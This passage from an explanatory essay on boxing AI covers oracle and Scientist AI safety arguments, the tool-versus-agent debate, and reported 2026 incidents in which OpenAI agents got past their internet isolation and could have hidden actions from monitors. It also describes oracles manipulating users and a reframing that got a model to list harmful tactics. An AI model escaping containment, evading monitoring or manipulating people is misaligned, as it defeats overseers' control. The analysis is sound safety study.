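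But the mistakes might not be independent. A predictor that wrongly believed chatbots can't harm anyone's mental health would misjudge all 10,000 messages because of that one error. Bengio and colleagues say that their calculation is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also expect such a belief to conflict with other evidence, which would increase the training error. That would often be true, but it doesn't give a value for R. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

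They expect C to be small because training never rewards the effects of answers, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but again nobody has measured C. They also offer a simpler argument that doesn't need C or R. With enough data and computing power, the predictor should approach the honest posterior, and it would then be safe if the posterior with its check is safe. That argument doesn't guarantee the safety of a predictor that people could train in practice.

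The bound covers only danger from the predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, rigged training data, misuse, and the safety of agents built around the predictor. They leave groups of interacting predictors to future work. If several predictors each assume that the others will behave in a certain way, they might create problems like those of competing counterfactual oracles.

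### Making the world easier to predict

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that an oracle answering questions in a persistent world is already an agent, whose actions are the text it outputs. Even if its only goal is to minimise future prediction errors, it can benefit from controlling events so that its forecasts come true, or from manipulating people into asking questions with more predictable answers.

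For example, an oracle might correctly predict 60% of football results and 99% of high tides. If it made its football answers so tedious that people asked only about tides, its overall accuracy would rise without it getting any better at forecasting.

Scientist AI's training does not reward this behaviour, because the football results and tide tables are already in the data, and no answer can change them or affect which questions come next. Training without consequences therefore answers part of the objection.

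But developers could reintroduce the reward without meaning to. Suppose a company releases two predictors and keeps the one whose customers report fewer wrong forecasts. If that predictor did better by steering people towards easy questions, the company has rewarded manipulation. Bengio and colleagues prohibit this kind of selection, but a company would find it hard to ignore how well its product works. It would also face commercial pressure to turn the predictor into an agent.

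As with the episodic oracles, a goal might arise without any reward for it. A network with the goal of giving accurate answers could do as well on the fixed data as one that only calculated probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would either show up in the predictor's explanations or require a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. Their predictor is also stateless (it keeps no memory between questions), which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. Training without consequences therefore removes an important cause of unwanted goals, but it has not been shown to prevent them entirely.

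### When a true answer helps the wrong person

Even a perfectly honest oracle with no goals could do harm, because an answer that helps one person may also help that person's enemy. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 how to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said a coworker might be trying to make them unhappy and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics.

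They study this problem using games between a defender and an attacker, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Their Theorem 2 shows that an AI advising the players cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, its advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, its advice leaves the attacker unable to work out his.
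- **No situational awareness:** it gives the same advice to both players, along with everything they need to understand it.

The theorem applies to almost all such games. It assumes that the attacker can solve systems of linear equations and any problem the defender can solve.

Suppose a guard can watch one of two warehouses each night, and a thief can break into one. A successful break-in costs $3 million at the north warehouse and $1 million at the south one, but the thief gets nothing if the guard is there. An oracle advises the guard to watch the north warehouse on three nights out of four, chosen at random. The average loss is then $750,000 a night, whichever warehouse the thief chooses.

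If the thief hears this advice, he can likewise look for a strategy that makes the guard's average loss the same wherever she watches. If he goes north with probability q, her average loss in millions is 1 − q when she watches the north and 3q when she watches the south. Setting these equal gives q = ¼. This game is small enough to solve without an oracle. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones matter, and the attacker can work that out from the defender's best strategy.

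This result is weaker than it may sound. The guard who follows her advice still loses no more than $750,000 a night on average, however much the thief knows. In a larger game, she may lose only the advantage she would have had over a thief who chose badly. The result also matters only if the attacker needs help to find his best strategy, which depends on an unproved conjecture about how hard these problems are.

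A simpler game in the same work shows how public advice can lose all its value. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and attacker each search one. If exactly one finds the treasure, that player keeps it. Otherwise, each gets a payoff of ½.

| Who learns where the treasure is | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody | ½ |
| Only the defender | ¾ |
| Both players | ½ |

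If the defender alone knows where the treasure is, she always searches the right place. The attacker guesses wrong half the time, leaving her the whole treasure, and right half the time, leaving her half, so she gets ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of it on average. If both players know, they always split it equally. The oracle answers honestly in both cases, but its answer helps the defender only if the attacker doesn't hear it.

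Withholding some answers can help the defender. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game with four equally likely situations. Only the defender's choice affects the result in two of them, and only the attacker's does in the other two. If the oracle always reveals the situation, each player wins half the time. If it reveals the situation only when the defender's choice matters, and gives the same uninformative reply otherwise, she wins every time her choice matters and half the time when it doesn't, which raises her overall win rate from ½ to ¾. Scientist AI's release software could follow a similar policy, although finding the best one can be extremely difficult even in fairly simple games.

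An oracle can also reveal information by staying silent. Suppose it can publicly prove that a company's computer defences are strong, and does so whenever this would help the company. Hackers avoid the companies with proven defences, infer that the rest are weak, and attack those severely. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the oracle lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. A binding rule never to answer questions about anyone's defences would prevent this.

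A boxed AI has an advantage over a public one here, because its supervisor can tell only the defender where the treasure is. AI companies already do something similar when they offer their strongest models to approved organisations first. But attackers can pretend to be defenders, and roles can change. Advice that helps a company stop a hacker might also let it sabotage the hacker's computers, and it is then less clear which of them the oracle should help.

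### Honesty in place of friendliness

Scientist AI's developers must train it to be honest and to have no goals that its answers could serve. It doesn't have to be friendly or obedient. If somebody asks which of a thousand compounds is most likely to be lethal, an honest predictor would give its best estimate, even if the answer could be used to kill people. The supervisor and the release rules have to prevent that harm.

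People must therefore decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand an AI searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They can accept an imperfect definition because their predictor is not supposed to search for loopholes.

A predictor with no goals could still be part of a system that has one. For example, a short program could propose a thousand actions, ask the predictor which is most likely to make the program's owner rich, and carry out that action. If the owner also used the predictor to screen out harmful actions, the program would favour harmful actions that the definition of harm failed to cover.

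*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. These safeguards are especially important because a training error could make both the predictor's answers and its estimates of how harmful they are unreliable.

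## How developers used their strongest models in 2026

Even a perfect box is useful only if its owners are content to read what the AI produces, rather than connect the AI to the internet and let it do the work itself. People were already arguing in 2012 about whether owners would show that restraint, long before anyone had an AI capable enough to put the question to the test.

### A map that doesn't drive the car

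Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice. Google Maps has no goal of its own, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

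Karnofsky thought a far more intelligent AI could work the same way. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then displays the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can leave out the second. He expected advanced AI would normally be built as a tool, since nearly all existing software could run as one, and he hoped such a tool would help researchers work out how to build a friendly agent.

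Yudkowsky replied that displaying the answer is harder than it sounds. An AI that has compared billions of plans can't show them all to a person, so it must choose what to report, and someone has to define what makes a good choice. It might report that a certain DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer, but biologists can't even confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. If the programmers require plans that people find understandable, the AI will be choosing its words for their effect on the reader.

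He also denied that most software waits for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that need their approval because those are the ones they interact with.

Neither man predicted the next decade very well. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum discussion about eleven years later, one participant called both sides "fairly wrong", saying that AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted but was still "extremely non-agentic". Another participant thought agents were still coming, and promised to admit a serious mistake if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete in five years, unable to take long series of actions without a human. The prediction came true in about three years. By 2026, Claude could translate a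 program as large as Bun, running commands and tests as it went.

### Why agents might beat tools

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic and a technical reason to expect this outcome. The economic reason is that people are slow. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to plan a delivery and a dispatcher takes another ten to approve it. Making the AI a hundred times faster cuts the total from twenty minutes to just over ten. Removing the dispatcher as well cuts it to six seconds.

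The dispatcher may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. Grandmasters initially chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, teams increasingly lost from around 2007 because of the human's mistakes, sometimes a click on the wrong square. Removing people is easy to justify in chess, though, because a bad move can only lose a game. An owner has more reason to keep a slow human check when a mistake could be irreversible.

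The technical reason is that an AI can learn and reason better if it chooses what to do next. For example, an electrician looking for a single break in a cable with 1,024 sections can test whether the current reaches any joint. By testing the middle joint, then the middle of the faulty half, and so on, the electrician finds the break in ten tests. If the electrician had to choose all the tests in advance, they would need to test all 1,023 joints to be sure of finding it.

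Gwern adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so with enough data to learn when other actions don't help, it should do at least as well as a tool. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the agent needs a network connection. A boxed AI could ask its supervisor to test the ten joints, and Karnofsky had already suggested that a tool could recommend which data to collect. Many of the choices Gwern describes, such as which part of a question to focus on or how long to think, happen entirely inside the computer. The technical argument is therefore much stronger against a predictor trained on fixed records than against an agent in a box, while the economic argument applies to both.

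A tool may also recommend that it be given more control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its owner's most effective resources. If a hospital asks its AI for the best plan to shorten waiting times, the best plan may be to put the AI in charge of appointments. The AI doesn't need a hidden goal to suggest this, and the suggestion may be correct.

### What isolation costs on a task

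One way to measure how much less useful a model is in isolation is to give it the same tasks with and without tools. The difference would overstate the loss, however, because an isolated model could still use many tools that don't need the internet, such as a compiler and a set of tests.

Suppose an AI needs 500 rounds of testing to finish a program, each round takes five minutes, and a person needs fifteen minutes to carry code out of the box and bring the results back. (These figures are invented.)

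| Arrangement | Total time | A person's time |
|---|---|---|
| The AI runs the tests on a connected computer | 42 hours | None |
| The AI runs the tests inside the box, and a person copies out the finished program | 42 hours | 15 minutes |
| A person carries the code and results for every round | 167 hours | 125 hours |

Isolation adds almost no time here if people can put everything the AI needs into the box beforehand, but the work takes four times as long if they can't. When the task is itself an action in the outside world, such as booking a flight or answering a customer's email, no equipment inside the box would replace the connection.

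A company can choose something between a "tool" and an "agent". It could let an AI act freely on a sealed computer and release only the finished work. It would lose the most money on jobs that need continuous access to other people's systems, which include many of the jobs customers want done.

### Letting the AI out on purpose

Most discussion of boxing is about whether the AI can escape. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, drawing on his earlier survey with Roman Yampolskiy, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), asks what happens if the owner opens the door. He gives several reasons why somebody might:

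- A business could earn more with an autonomous AI, or fear that its competitors will.
- The AI's makers might come to see it as something like their child and think it wrong to confine it.
- They might believe, correctly or not, that it is safe.
- Someone who is dying, or losing a war, might prefer a small chance of rescue to near-certain death.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala later added criminal and terrorist motives for releasing an AI. The AI could also end up in control without leaving its box. Officials can avoid blame when something goes wrong by following the AI's recommendations, so they might gradually stop questioning them.

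Sotala notes that an established company has more to lose from a malfunction, which gives start-ups an opening to try autonomous AI first. But large potential losses don't always deter people. Trading companies already trusted programs with enormous sums when a software glitch lost one of them, Knight Capital, $440 million in 2012.

His strongest point is that one group's caution does limited good if another group later builds a similar AI and releases it. Falling costs make this more likely. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs for a fixed task fall fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. They warn that the trend might not last that long. If it does, thousands of organisations could afford what only a few can now, and any one of them could release its AI.

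*If Anyone Builds It* first answers whether developers can keep AI in a box with "They won't." It argues that companies connect AI to email and the web because a connected AI earns more. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports this prediction about companies' motives and products.

In August, OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. In December, OpenAI agreed to continue and to offer its more capable Astra models to more developers through the tool, now called Grok Build. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement included stronger protections on how people could use the models. These protections may have addressed OpenAI's original concern, so the wider access doesn't prove that it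 valued revenue over safety.

### Eleven days without tools

In 2026, agents from several developers reached real systems from inside tests that the developers had meant to isolate. One incident, in July, involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework.

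OpenAI responded in August by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume.

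Meeting the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays" to research, and the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. The company said in a statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that this had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

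On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and soon announced a pause on "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that this was the company's second pause in three months.

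Under the wording of the pause, OpenAI could still run its most capable models without tools and use its less capable models as before. It later said it had resumed "internal inference", which suggests that the pause applied to work inside the company and not to customers' use of products it had already released.

The pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and OpenAI also had to pay for the security work. It also abandoned training of the model involved in the incident, even though the training had correctly penalised that behaviour. When OpenAI resumed training its other models, it barred them from the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

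For eleven days, a leading developer restricted its own use of its strongest models to something close to answers alone, and it evidently found that bearable. It ended the restriction by strengthening the containment around its agents rather than replacing them with tools that only display answers. This is roughly what Gwern's economic argument predicts, though a company that cared only about speed would not have paused at all.

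### Walls around a busy agent

OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training run was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found further ways to reach the internet. Some relied on previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and others on mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services.

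OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses and had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. However, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The Straits Times reported that by then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

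These incidents are strong evidence that isolation can fail at a well-funded company that is trying to maintain it, but weaker evidence about a machine that only produces output. The agents had tools and ran code on computers that had to exchange data with other systems, so there were many connections to get wrong. Christiano's register has far fewer. But human engineers would also build that box and could make false assumptions about it, and it would have to contain a superintelligence, which the 2026 systems were not.

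The September incident also shows why a contained agent's goal matters. The agent's task was to find information about a particular person, and its search tool had returned irrelevant results. It looked outside its containment because that would help it finish the task. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was seeking freedom or power. Even an ordinary task gives an AI a reason to leave if the answer is easier to find outside.

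An obedient agent would have stopped at the restriction and reported that the search tool wasn't working. Obedience matters far more for a connected agent than for the AI whose output goes through a proof checker, because the connected agent may act before anyone has checked its actions. The agent must follow its supervisor's intentions about methods as well as results.

### Work that needed no connection

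Some of the most valuable AI work of recent years was text that people could take their time reading. The verified proofs are the clearest examples. Genewein and colleagues list several others, including faster methods for multiplying matrices, proposals for treating diseases with existing drugs, and draft patches for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux. Laboratories and software companies could use any of these without giving the AI access to their systems.

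The AIs may still have used tools to produce these results. An AI has to run code to validate a flaw in Linux, and one that improves an algorithm will usually test it. But both can be done on a sealed computer. The results therefore count against the claim that useful AI must be able to act on the outside world, though they don't support Karnofsky's hope for an AI that never acts at all.

Owners would also lose least by isolating an AI that does research or software design, because they can wait for the finished product. OpenAI's pauses show that at least one developer would accept delay when it thought the danger was serious enough. But those pauses lasted weeks and came after incidents. A superintelligence might have to stay isolated for years while competitors sold agents that could do the same work immediately.
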